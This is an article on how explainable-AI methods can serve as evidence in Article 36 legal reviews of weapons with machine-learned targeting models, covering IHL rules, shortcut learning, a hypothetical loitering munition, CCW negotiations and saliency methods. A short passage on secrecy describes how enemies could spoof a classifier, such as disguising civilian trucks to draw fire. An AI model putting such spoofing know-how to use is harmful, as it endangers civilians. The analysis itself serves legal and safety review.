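# Explainable AI as Evidence in Legal Reviews of Learned Weapons

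## Legal reviews and the problem of learned targeting models

Explainable artificial intelligence is a group of methods for giving people an account of why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. In the law of armed conflict, a legal review is a state's determination of whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Explanation methods become relevant to a review when a weapon, or a tool that advises the people who fire it, contains a targeting model, which is a machine-learning model whose output identifies, ranks or selects possible targets. The reviewer has to foresee how such a weapon will behave in war. Its makers can usually report how often the model was right in tests, but often cannot say why. Explanation methods are an attempt to supply the reasons, and the reviewer has to decide how much to rely on them.

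### What Article 36 requires

The duty to review comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds that state. The state may not field the weapon if every normal use would be unlawful, but when only some uses would be, the reviewer attaches conditions.

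Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives the example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle's use to the conditions in which it works.

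More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol. The United States and Israel are not, though both carry out reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would also bind states outside the treaty. Far fewer states appear to conduct reviews than have joined the Protocol. Buchan cites a 2019 article that put the number known to do so at fewer than 20, but that figure is old and can include only states whose practice has become public. The UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) describes a 2015 forum at which fourteen states compared their procedures.

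The treaty prescribes no review procedure. Some states keep a standing committee, but a temporary one or a single official would also satisfy Article 36. Reviewers are primarily lawyers who need only enough technical knowledge to understand training records and test results, so they rely on engineers, who often work for the manufacturer. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja point out in *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, 2025) that companies may hold much of the performance data and that contracts and proprietary claims can hinder sharing it. A state that buys a weapon must still conduct its own review and cannot substitute the seller's assurance or another state's approval.

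States usually keep their reviews secret for reasons of national security, since a record of where a weapon fails would be useful to an enemy. As Buchan notes, this secrecy leads outsiders to doubt whether some reviews are rigorous, or happen at all. Public knowledge of how reviewers handle learned models therefore comes mostly from guidance, diplomatic statements and scholarship, and very little from the reviews themselves.

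### The rules a reviewer applies

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight. Three of its rules matter most for targeting.

- Distinction: attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
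- Precautions: attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm to a minimum, and must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Recognising an object is only part of complying with any of these rules. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives several vehicle examples. A tank is a military objective by its nature, but a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is one only while it serves that use. A weapon that targets utility trucks converted by enemy soldiers runs a high risk of striking similar trucks full of fleeing civilians, which could look the same in an image.

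The ICRC's view of indiscriminate attacks bears directly on learned models. It considers an attack indiscriminate if a commander activates an autonomous weapon against enemy military vehicles without knowing whether other objects could also trigger a strike, or which ones, regardless of what the weapon hits. The ICRC also holds that a reviewer must find such a weapon understandable, predictable and explainable, although lawyers disagree about whether existing law requires an explanation as such.

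### Tools that only advise

Many targeting models only produce a list or a marked map, and people decide what to attack. Whether Article 36 covers these models depends on the meaning of "means of warfare", which Buchan takes to include equipment that is not itself a weapon but has a direct impact on a force's offensive capability. On that reading, the Israeli systems Lavender, which marks people as suspected members of armed groups, and Gospel, which identifies buildings and other structures as targets, both need review, even though human officers make the final decision. Software that maps terrain or helps a pilot navigate would not need review under the same reading.

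The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it reviews software only if the software is an integral element of a weapon. Goussac and Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute article, favour a less formal test, under which states would review a tool if international law regulates its function in any way. This seems the better approach for targeting models, because the same trained network can run in a missile or on an analyst's computer, and it will make the same mistakes in both.

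The ICRC calls for a new review whenever a software change affects how a weapon selects or engages targets, and retraining can do that without any change to the hardware. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life, but Buchan thinks the law requires a new review only after each material change.

### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier is a program that scores an image against each label on a fixed list. Modern classifiers are neural networks. The network receives the image as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function, such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces the scores, for instance a probability of 0.9 that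 the image shows a military vehicle.

Nobody writes the weights by hand. In the simplest case they start as random numbers, and a training program adjusts them using images that people have already labelled. For each image the program computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. A common choice is L = −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. With p = 0.9 the loss is about 0.11; with p = 0.1 it is about 2.3. Calculus then gives, for every weight w, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed a little, and the program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

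w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η (eta) sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over the whole collection many times. Developers keep some labelled images out of training as a test set. Test accuracy is the share of these images that the finished network labels correctly.

An engineer with access to the model can print every weight and redo the arithmetic for any image, but the arithmetic does not amount to a reason. Training adjusts the weights only to reduce the loss, so no step in it ties a particular weight to a property such as "has a turret". Each output depends on many weights, and each weight affects the scores of many images. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes eight networks trained to recognise military vehicles, each with between 0.3 million and 28 million learned numbers. No sentence like "military,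 because it has tracks and a gun barrel" appears among those numbers. The network may be computing something close to that sentence, or something else that gives the same answers on the test set.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with the target. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures made the same way, but no better than guessing when the positions changed, because it had been sorting by location rather than shape.

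A test set drawn from the same source as the training set could not have revealed this. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) would all score well on it. Only pictures that differ systematically from the training data can distinguish these rules. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had been identifying which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token visible in the image, and combining that with how common pneumonia was there.

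The best-known military example is probably fiction. In the usual version, the US Army trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs, and it seemed to work perfectly until someone noticed that the photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days and those of empty forest on sunny ones. In other versions, the photographs differed in the time of day or in how the film was developed. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay that collects these versions, finds no original source. It traces the story to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s, and recommends using real cases instead.

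There are real cases involving military vehicles. MSTAR is a public set of radar images of ten vehicle types, on which modern networks score about 99 percent. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the thin frame of ground that remained. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. This shows that the ground contains information about the vehicle type, but it does not quite prove that a network trained on whole images uses that information, since the vehicle alone is enough for 98.5 percent accuracy.

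Li and colleagues come closer to proving it. For networks trained on complete images, they divided the credit for correct recognition among the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground. The ground's share ranged from 27 to 50 percent and was largest in the network with the highest test accuracy.

Shaya also tested networks in new scenery, using a second set of radar images that covers 40 types of civilian vehicle. A network trained in two plain landscapes scored 97 percent on fresh images from those landscapes but 23 percent among factories, city streets and woodland. Another network, trained and tested with most of the background removed, scored 31 percent in the new scenes. So reliance on the background had caused some of the errors, but it accounts for only a small part of the drop in accuracy. A reviewer who found and removed this reliance would still have a model that fails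 in new places. The size of the effect may well differ in ordinary photographs.

### A running case, and three questions it separates

A hypothetical weapon illustrates the problem. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. A camera looks down, and a classifier labels each vehicle in view as military or civilian. The munition strikes a vehicle labelled military unless an operator, watching over a data link, cancels in time. The classifier is an integral part of the weapon, so it falls within Article 36.

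All the numbers in this case are invented too. The developer trained the classifier on 40,000 aerial photographs. Most of the military vehicles in the photographs stood on dirt tracks at an army training ground, and most of the civilian ones stood on paved roads. On a test set of photographs from the same places, the model correctly labelled 96 percent of the military vehicles and 97 percent of the civilian ones.

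Discussions of learned targeting models often conflate how often a model is right, why it is right, and whether a person can tell when it is wrong.

The test score measures how often the model is right, but even for that purpose it must be interpreted carefully. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass beneath the munition and 20 of them are military (invented figures again). At the tested error rates, the model would correctly flag about 19 of those 20, along with about 29 of the 980 civilian vehicles. Most of the vehicles it marked for attack would be civilian, even if it made errors only at the rates the developer had reported. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* draws a related distinction between reliability, which is how often a system fails, and predictability, which is how it will perform in a particular circumstance. The developer's figures give little indication of how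 the model will perform over a village where farmers drive pick-up trucks on dirt tracks.

That depends on why the model is right. If it responds to the shape of the vehicle, the village may not be a serious problem. If it responds to the dirt, every farm truck is a likely target, and a commander who does not know this is in the position the ICRC calls indiscriminate. Two models with the same test score could differ on this point. Even if the model is right for a sound reason, some legal questions would remain, because the label "military" describes a type of vehicle and IHL protects some military vehicles, such as army ambulances on medical duty.

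Whether an operator can tell when the model is wrong depends on the operator as much as on the model. An operator with clear video might recognize a farm truck without any explanation from the model. Another might see the truck labeled "military", with a convincing explanation, and let the strike go ahead. An explanation can be accurate and still fail to help the operator.

Methods for explaining a model's output fall into four broad families:

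- Feature attributions give each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output; for an image the result is usually a saliency map, a heat map that might glow over the truck or over the track beneath it.
- Concept-based explanations describe the model's behaviour in terms of properties that people can name, such as "gun barrel" or "red cross emblem".
- Mechanistic interpretability studies the network's internal components to find the computation that produces its behaviour.
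- Interpretable-by-design models do without a separate explanation method, because their builders give them reasoning steps that a person can read.

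## Deciding what an explanation must show

These methods all produce an output, such as a heat map, a list of concepts or a diagram of a network's components, but whether it counts as evidence depends on what the reviewer is trying to establish. "The model is explainable" is not a legal finding, so it makes more sense to start from the determination that Article 36 requires and turn it into claims about the model that an explanation could support or undermine. For a targeting model, the three main claims are that the model responds to features of military objectives, that people can anticipate its effects, and that the reviewer knows the limits within which it works.

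Reviewers should write down beforehand what would count against each claim. A reassuring heat map, such as one that highlights a tank, is evidence only if a different heat map could have led the reviewer to reject the weapon.

### Three claims about the model

Complying with the rule of distinction depends on the model responding to features of military objectives. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that states may not use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021), a legal study of military AI whose workings people cannot follow, cites Switzerland's position that it must be possible to ensure a weapon's operation will not lead to outcomes that violate that rule.

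For the loitering munition, the claim gains support if the classifier gives a vehicle the same label when the background changes. Suppose (all numbers invented) that the developer takes 200 correctly labeled photographs of military vehicles on dirt tracks and edits each one to replace the track with a paved road. If 194 keep the label "military", the track matters little. If only 120 do, the model has been relying on the track. The reverse edit matters more to civilians. The developer would edit photographs of 200 farm trucks to place them on dirt tracks, and each truck whose label changed to "military" would represent a possible strike on a civilian vehicle.

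A feature of the vehicle itself, such as olive paint, can still be a shortcut, because people buy old army trucks and do not always repaint them. Some military objectives, such as civilian vehicles that an army has requisitioned, have no distinguishing feature that a camera could record, so no explanation of an image classifier could support the claim for them. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls on states to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because these are less likely to have become civilian by the time of the strike.

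Proportionality and precautions depend on anticipating effects. Kwik and Van Engers note that the treaty rules use phrases such as "may be expected to cause", which assume that an attacker can foresee what a weapon will do. An explanation supports the claim that an attacker can do so if it helps somebody predict what the model will do next. To test this, the reviewer can give 100 new photographs to engineers who have studied the explanation and ask them to pick the 20 they think the model will label wrongly. Suppose the model gets 20 wrong (these figures are invented too). If the engineers picked 16 of those, the explanation has captured something about how the model behaves. If they picked only four, they have done no better than chance, since 20 random picks would include four of the errors on average.

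An explanation that passes this check still covers only part of what a commander has to foresee. Kwik and Van Engers add the number of other people and machines in the area, whether they are hostile, friendly or indifferent, and the countermeasures an enemy might take. The claim fails if the model changes after the review, because the explanation describes only the reviewed version. Buchan warns that a system that keeps learning in service may develop behaviour that nobody saw in testing.

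Reviewers need to know the limits of use because the conditions they attach to a weapon are useful only if commanders can tell when those conditions apply. The best finding is that errors cluster in circumstances people can observe, such as snow or long early-morning shadows, and that the explanation shows why. A bad finding is that the errors have no common cause, or have one that nobody in the field could notice, such as a change in how the camera compresses its images.

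The people who use a weapon also need to know its limits. Kwik and Van Engers cite the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An inquiry found that a main cause was too little attention during design to finding the system's weaknesses, so the operators did not know about them either.

William Boothby, a retired deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, argues in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that testers need a complete list of the factors that can make an AI system perform wrongly, including hacking and corrupted software, and must test for all of them. Kwik and Van Engers quote two computer scientists who say that nobody can write a complete list of the scenarios in which a complex system may fail. The computer scientists are probably right about a camera flying over open country. An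 explanation can help testers choose which conditions to test first, but it cannot show that the list is complete.

### Whether good test results are enough

Buchan thinks that a good test record is not enough by itself to show that a weapon complies with the law. Tests may show that a weapon is very successful at telling combatants from civilians, but without a sound technical explanation for that record, its compliance "may be more luck than judgement". In Buchan's view, technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to limit the weapon to defensive use or to stable and predictable environments, or require direct human control throughout. If such measures are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may decide that the state cannot field the weapon.

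"Luck" here must mean that the test happened to match the battlefield, so the model is right for a reason that held at the training ground and may not hold elsewhere. It cannot mean ordinary chance, because a program that flipped a coin would get 96 or more out of 100 photographs right less than once in 10²³ attempts. On this reading, Buchan's argument is about carrying results over to new conditions, and it is stronger the newer the conditions are. A gun that defends a ship against missiles over open sea may face much the same conditions in war as in its trials, and a shortcut in its software might go on working for years. Buchan's remedies fit this reading, since limiting an unexplained system to stable environments would make little sense if the lack of an explanation were itself the legal defect.

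Boothby raises the same worry, asking whether it is enough that a system gave acceptable answers in tests if it may have reached them for the wrong reasons and could later follow the same logic to a disastrous result. Boothby gives no firm answer, but expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree, with the required level depending on the system's function and the consequences of failure. For a decision to use a nuclear weapon, the required level might be ten out of ten. This seems sensible, but Boothby does not say what would justify a given score.

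The opposing view is that weapons law concerns effects and has never required a causal account of how a weapon produces them. None of these writers defends that view in full, but several support parts of it. Kwik and Van Engers acknowledge that IHL does not explicitly ban opaque AI or demand perfect accuracy. They also cite an argument that reviewers should assess a weapon's reliability by its overall performance, so that an isolated malfunction does not make it unlawful. One of their examples is the M-87 Orkan, a rocket system. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered where its rockets could be expected to land, and regarded it as indiscriminate because its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb.

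In *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article for the national security site Lawfare, Salmanowitz (2018) adds that an explanation would not change a weapon's capacity to distinguish. A classifier that can tell a tank from a truck can do so whether or not anyone knows how. People cannot always give their reasons either. Kwik and Van Engers note that soldiers often have to judge by intuition whether an approaching civilian is a threat. Boothby responds to this kind of comparison by arguing that people can identify, understand and learn from human errors, which may be impossible, or take too long, with an AI system.

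The rocket example supports the effects view less than it first appears to, because lawyers did not need to demand a causal account that engineers already had. Engineers know how range and wind affect where a rocket lands, so they can use firings at one distance to predict where it will land at another. No comparable theory lets them predict a classifier's score in a village from its score at a training ground, and Shaya's radar experiments showed that accuracy can fall steeply in new scenery. Article 36 concerns future use, so a reviewer who cares only about effects still needs some reason to expect the effects seen in tests to recur. A faithful explanation could provide that reason, but so could a large set of tests in real villages.

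Salmanowitz takes a position between the two. Explanations would help testers see which cues a system relied on, and so learn the limits of its ability to distinguish. Debate could then move from whether anyone can predict the weapon's behaviour to whether it is accurate enough. Salmanowitz also imagines a weapon that attacks only if its own explanation meets set criteria. The article appeared before the results of the explainable AI programme then under way at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), and Salmanowitz acknowledges that the whole discussion depends on such work succeeding. The argument also assumes that the explanations would accurately reflect how the model works, which is far from guaranteed.

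Kwik and Van Engers make the most detailed case that opacity can itself break the law. They look at a state's duties before, during and after an attack:

- Before use, the state has to evaluate the weapon's reliability. Opacity makes it hard to guarantee any standard of safety when real conditions differ from the training data, and developers can correct only the weaknesses they can interpret.
- When planning an attack, a commander has to foresee its effects, but cannot realistically audit an algorithm while lives are at stake. A reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in that situation is enough. Kwik and Van Engers cite a suggestion that knowing how inputs affect outputs would probably suffice.
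- After an attack, the state has to investigate possible violations, stop them from happening again and hold people responsible.

Their most original argument concerns the last of these duties. Criminal responsibility usually depends on what a person knew or could foresee. They discuss *United States v. Coscia*, a 2017 appeal ruling about a trader whose software placed false orders to manipulate a market. The court found intent largely because of testimony that the trader had asked for software with that function. If he had told a learning system only to maximise profit, and it had discovered the trick by itself, he would have been much harder to convict. A commander whose munition had learned to attack farm trucks could make a similar defence, because the system's high opacity would have kept the commander from knowing what it had learned.

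Kwik and Van Engers conclude that a state arguably cannot use a fully opaque weapon and still comply fully with IHL. But they treat opacity as a matter of degree, and a model with an extensive test record is no longer fully opaque, because the tests show how its outputs vary with its inputs. If that kind of knowledge is enough for a commander, testing can meet much of the need before and during an attack.

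Test results are less useful to an investigator, because a score of 97 percent doesn't explain why the munition struck one particular truck. The munition's computer does not survive the strike, but if the operator's station saved the last images from the data link, an engineer could run them through an identical copy of the model and edit the scene until the label changed. An Article 36 review must determine whether use of the weapon would be "prohibited". It is doubtful that a state's difficulty in investigating an attack makes it so, since the duty to investigate is a separate obligation.

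The law does not appear to require an explanation as such. Good test results can be enough when the tests represent the conditions of use, but the developer's tests of the loitering munition do not represent use in a village. The reviewer could demand tests over villages or evidence that the classifier relies on the shape of the vehicle, or could restrict the munition to places like the training ground. Nothing in Article 36 favours one of these options over the others.

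### What states have committed to

Several governments have accepted explainability as policy. NATO's 2021 strategy on artificial intelligence made "explainability and traceability" one of its six principles of responsible use. The US Department of Defense's 2020 principles use the word "traceable" to cover both auditable methods and an appropriate understanding of the technology among relevant staff. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy has a principle called "understanding", which requires relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. All three use the word "appropriate" or a variant of it, and none specifies a method or a threshold. Buchan also notes that Article 36 does not require legal reviewers to assess a weapon against principles on the responsible use of military AI. An official could refuse to buy the munition because nobody can explain it, but that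 would be a policy decision.

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) has been the body deciding whether to put similar language into an international text. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, and decides by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 it negotiated a "set of elements" for a possible future instrument.

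The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft of 18 December, would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. States should also ensure that people understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations, both through testing, including realistic simulations, and through guidance and training for commanders and operators. The draft also calls for understandable interfaces and for measures that stop a system from significantly changing its mission parameters through real-time learning. It never uses the word "explainable", and a state could follow all of these provisions without finding out why a model chose a label, so the draft is close to the effects view.

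By the summer, explainability had been added to the text. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists another version dated 5 June and a draft final report circulated on 7 July. According to the ICRC's working paper, the July draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how these weapons operate. The ICRC saw this requirement, together with the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, as a way to apply the existing prohibition of indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

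The United Nations' machine-made transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records delegations arguing over the new terms on 2 September. Mexico, Peru, Spain and Panama wanted to keep them, and Spain regarded them as fundamental to compliance with IHL. Australia would accept them with a qualifier such as "adequately". It said that the terms have separate technical meanings, and that what mattered was that a system be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep the weapon's functioning and effects lawful. Japan and Singapore supported a qualifier. A version after the July draft had evidently dropped "adequately", since Singapore spoke of reinstating the qualifier and the ICRC's account of the July draft includes the phrase "adequately predictable and reliable".

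Australia's version of this qualifier sets a usable standard, even if it might look like a loophole, because it ties the amount of explanation to the judgement that somebody has to make. An unqualified duty to be "explainable" could mean anything from one heat map to a full account of millions of weights.

The United Kingdom said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, although they are common technical terms and appear in national and multilateral statements on responsible use. It asked for the word "sufficiently" before "predictable", and wanted one sentence to focus on making a system's performance, behaviour and outputs explainable to the people who decide on its development and use. It thought this could include traceability, which mostly concerns reconstructing the data and logic behind an output. The British wording helpfully specifies who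 needs the explanation, and a reviewer deciding whether a weapon may enter service seems to be among those people.

A speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security suggested a way to avoid the argument over labels. Predictability may not be a separate rule of IHL, but nobody can assess proportionality or take precautions without it. The speaker argued that the draft already included explainability wherever it required people to understand a weapon's expected use and effects. The speaker said the draft lacked traceability, and proposed that states keep operational logs detailed enough to reconstruct how a weapon functioned. An investigator would also need such logs in the farm truck case.

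The chair circulated a revised draft the next day. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not see the disputed terms as agreed terms of IHL, but kept the paragraph because many others considered it important. The chair also added wording to clarify what the concepts meant and required. In the revision, the chair asked states to ensure only that people can understand these weapons, because it is difficult to ensure that they do. This is a weaker duty, which a state could meet by providing a clear manual even if nobody read it.

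The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September. The chair told the body preparing the CCW's review conference that the report's measures for reducing risk depend on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons can be understood. The chair's summary, in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, does not mention explainability, so it is unclear whether the word stayed in the adopted text. At the same meeting, Austria complained about deleted paragraphs and fundamental changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute. Because the text changed so much in the final week, neither the July draft nor the September revision is a reliable guide to the final wording, and a reviewer citing the report on this point should quote the adopted version.

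The report's description of an autonomous weapon could also affect what states review. It covers a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that this could include networked sensors and analysis software simply because they may contribute to an attack, and that states might then have to review them under Article 36. The loitering munition appears to fit the description, since it can strike without any action by the operator. It is less clear whether a program that only marks vehicles on a map fits.

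None of this is binding. The group recommended that the review conference in November 2026 endorse the elements, without deciding what kind of instrument they might become. Before the adoption, Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, stated that the elements create no new obligations and that the word "must" reflects only duties each state already has, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. So even if the adopted text does call for explainable weapons, it would at most show what states consider good practice, and would not by itself entitle a reviewer to reject a weapon that is not explainable.

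### Explainability and secrecy

One military objection is that an enemy who obtains a full explanation of how a weapon chooses its targets can predict what it will attack. Suppose an explanation shows that the munition's classifier depends heavily on gun barrels. Enemy crews could cover their barrels with canvas. They could also lay pipes across the roofs of civilian trucks to draw fire, which would be worse for civilians. Buchan describes a similar trick, altering a school bus so that a targeting system classifies it as a military transport.

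Designers sometimes respond to this danger by making a weapon less predictable. Kwik and Van Engers note that some randomness can stop enemies from exploiting fixed patterns but also makes the weapon harder for its own users to predict. They accept that states may have to remove randomness, or stop a model from learning after development, to make the weapon more interpretable, and that this could make it less versatile.

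The conflict is real but narrower than the objection suggests. The law requires a commander to foresee mainly which objects the weapon will attack and what harm will follow, while much of what an enemy wants to know is where the munition will be and when. A designer could randomise the flight path within an approved area and leave the classifier fixed, and the commander could still foresee nearly everything the law requires.

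That does not protect the classifier itself, and secrecy offers only partial protection. An enemy may learn about the gun barrels by watching which vehicles the munition attacks, or by capturing a munition that failed to explode. The owner's engineers would then be better off having found the weakness first, particularly when hundreds of munitions run the same software. Kwik and Van Engers similarly argue that when identical systems in service share a vulnerability, the military has its own interest in finding the cause of an error quickly.

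An explanation can also be useful in a legal review without being public. The reviewer can see all of it, while commanders receive only the conditions of use that follow from it. Even these conditions carry some risk if they leak, because an enemy who learned that the munition must not be used in snow would know when to move. Armies already protect similar information about other weapons.

Commercial secrecy may be a bigger obstacle for the reviewer. Türkiye's statement added that nothing in the UN report should be read as requiring anyone to share source code, proprietary technology or training data. The December draft had also allowed for commercial restrictions, but only on the exchange of review practices between states. A manufacturer could therefore supply heat maps while withholding the model that produced them. The reviewer could not then repeat the analysis or try it on photographs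 that the manufacturer did not choose. The state can prevent this by securing in the purchase contract, before paying for the weapon, the right to run the model on its own images and, if the planned analysis needs them, access to the weights.

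## Using saliency maps and feature attributions

A manufacturer that keeps its model secret may still give the reviewer heat maps that highlight every tank. Different methods often produce different maps from the same model and photograph. Some methods need the model's weights, while others need only a system that accepts images and returns scores, which a manufacturer may be more willing to supply.

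### Methods that need the weights

A plain gradient map applies the calculus of training to the image instead of the weights. For every pixel, the engineer computes how steeply the output would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter:

attribution of pixel i = |∂F(x)/∂xᵢ|

Here x is the image and F(x) is the model's score for the label "military". One backward pass through the network gives this value for every pixel, and the software draws large values as bright spots.

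The slope at one point can be a poor guide to what produced the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the output of 1 is due entirely to the input, but the slope is zero, so an attribution based on the slope is also zero. Image classifiers often behave similarly. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article in the online journal Distill, plots a classifier's score as an image fades in from black. The score for the correct label rises early and then hardly changes.

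Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a remedy called integrated gradients. The engineer picks a baseline image x′ that is supposed to contain no information, often a black one, and blends it into the real photograph in small steps. The software computes the gradient at every step, averages the results and multiplies the average by how much the pixel changed along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

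The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the input changed by 2, so the attribution is 1, the whole change in the output. The attributions of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. An engineer can use this property to check the arithmetic, because a sum that misses this total means the calculation used too few steps. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient computations per image are enough.

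They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies certain axioms, and a manufacturer might cite this as a mathematical guarantee. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They give four sets of axioms that do single the method out within a class of similar ones. Even the repaired theorems cover only how to divide the credit once somebody has chosen a baseline, and they do not determine which baseline an engineer should choose.

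*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced gradient-weighted class activation mapping, which works on the network's internal layers instead of on pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across the image. Each detector produces a grid, called a feature map, that records where its pattern appears and how strongly. The engineer runs the photograph through the network, saves the feature maps from the last convolutional layer, and computes the gradient of the "military" score with respect to each of their cells. Each map's weight is its average gradient. The software then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative totals to zero, and stretches the result over the photograph.

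The heatmap is coarse. A common network design ends with a grid of 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. A single cell can contain most of a 40-pixel-long truck and much of the track it is standing on. The heatmap's smooth edges come from stretching the grid to the size of the image and contain no extra detail.

All three methods compute gradients inside the network, so the reviewer's engineers need the weights, or at least a machine that the manufacturer has set up to return gradients. They could estimate a plain gradient from the outputs by brightening one pixel at a time, but an image of that size has about 50,000 pixels, and the manufacturer may round the scores so much that such small changes don't show up.

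### Methods that need only the outputs

Occlusion is the simplest method to explain to a lawyer. The engineer covers part of the photograph with a plain patch, runs the model again and records how far the score falls, then moves the patch and repeats. A large fall means the covered part mattered. The method can miss redundant features. If the model can recognise a tank from either its turret or its tracks, hiding only one of them barely changes the score, so both appear unimportant.

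LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, hides many parts at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide an image into patches of similar pixels and create a large number of versions in which a random selection of patches is grey. They run the model on every version and fit a simple formula to the scores:

g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + …

Each z′ is 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if it is grey, and each w is that patch's attribution. The software chooses the values of w that minimise Σ π(z) · (F(z) − g(z′))², where F(z) is the model's score for version z and π(z) gives more weight to versions that resemble the original. It also limits how many patches can have a nonzero attribution, to ten in the paper's image examples. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. A sum of separate contributions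 may describe the model badly even for versions close to the original photograph, but the engineer can measure this error, and the reviewer should ask for the measurement along with the map.

Ribeiro and colleagues also used attributions to find a problem that a test score had not revealed. They trained a program to sort messages from online discussion groups into "atheism" and "Christianity", and it was right on 94 percent of the messages they had held back for testing. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group.

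Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperated to earn it. For an image, the players are its parts. The engineer reveals the parts one at a time, notes how much the score rises when each appears, and averages over every possible order. For part i the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

Here n is the number of parts, and the sum runs over every group T that leaves out part i. The term v(T) is the model's score when only the parts in T are visible, and |T| is the number of parts in T. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the parts in which exactly T comes before i. An exact calculation needs a score for every combination, so three parts require eight images and twenty require more than a million. KernelSHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations, using a regression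 much like LIME's.

Shapley values are complete in the same sense as integrated gradients, but the two methods can divide the credit differently. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and both baselines are 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the whole path from the baseline. The Shapley method gives each input half, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who present this example, concede that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

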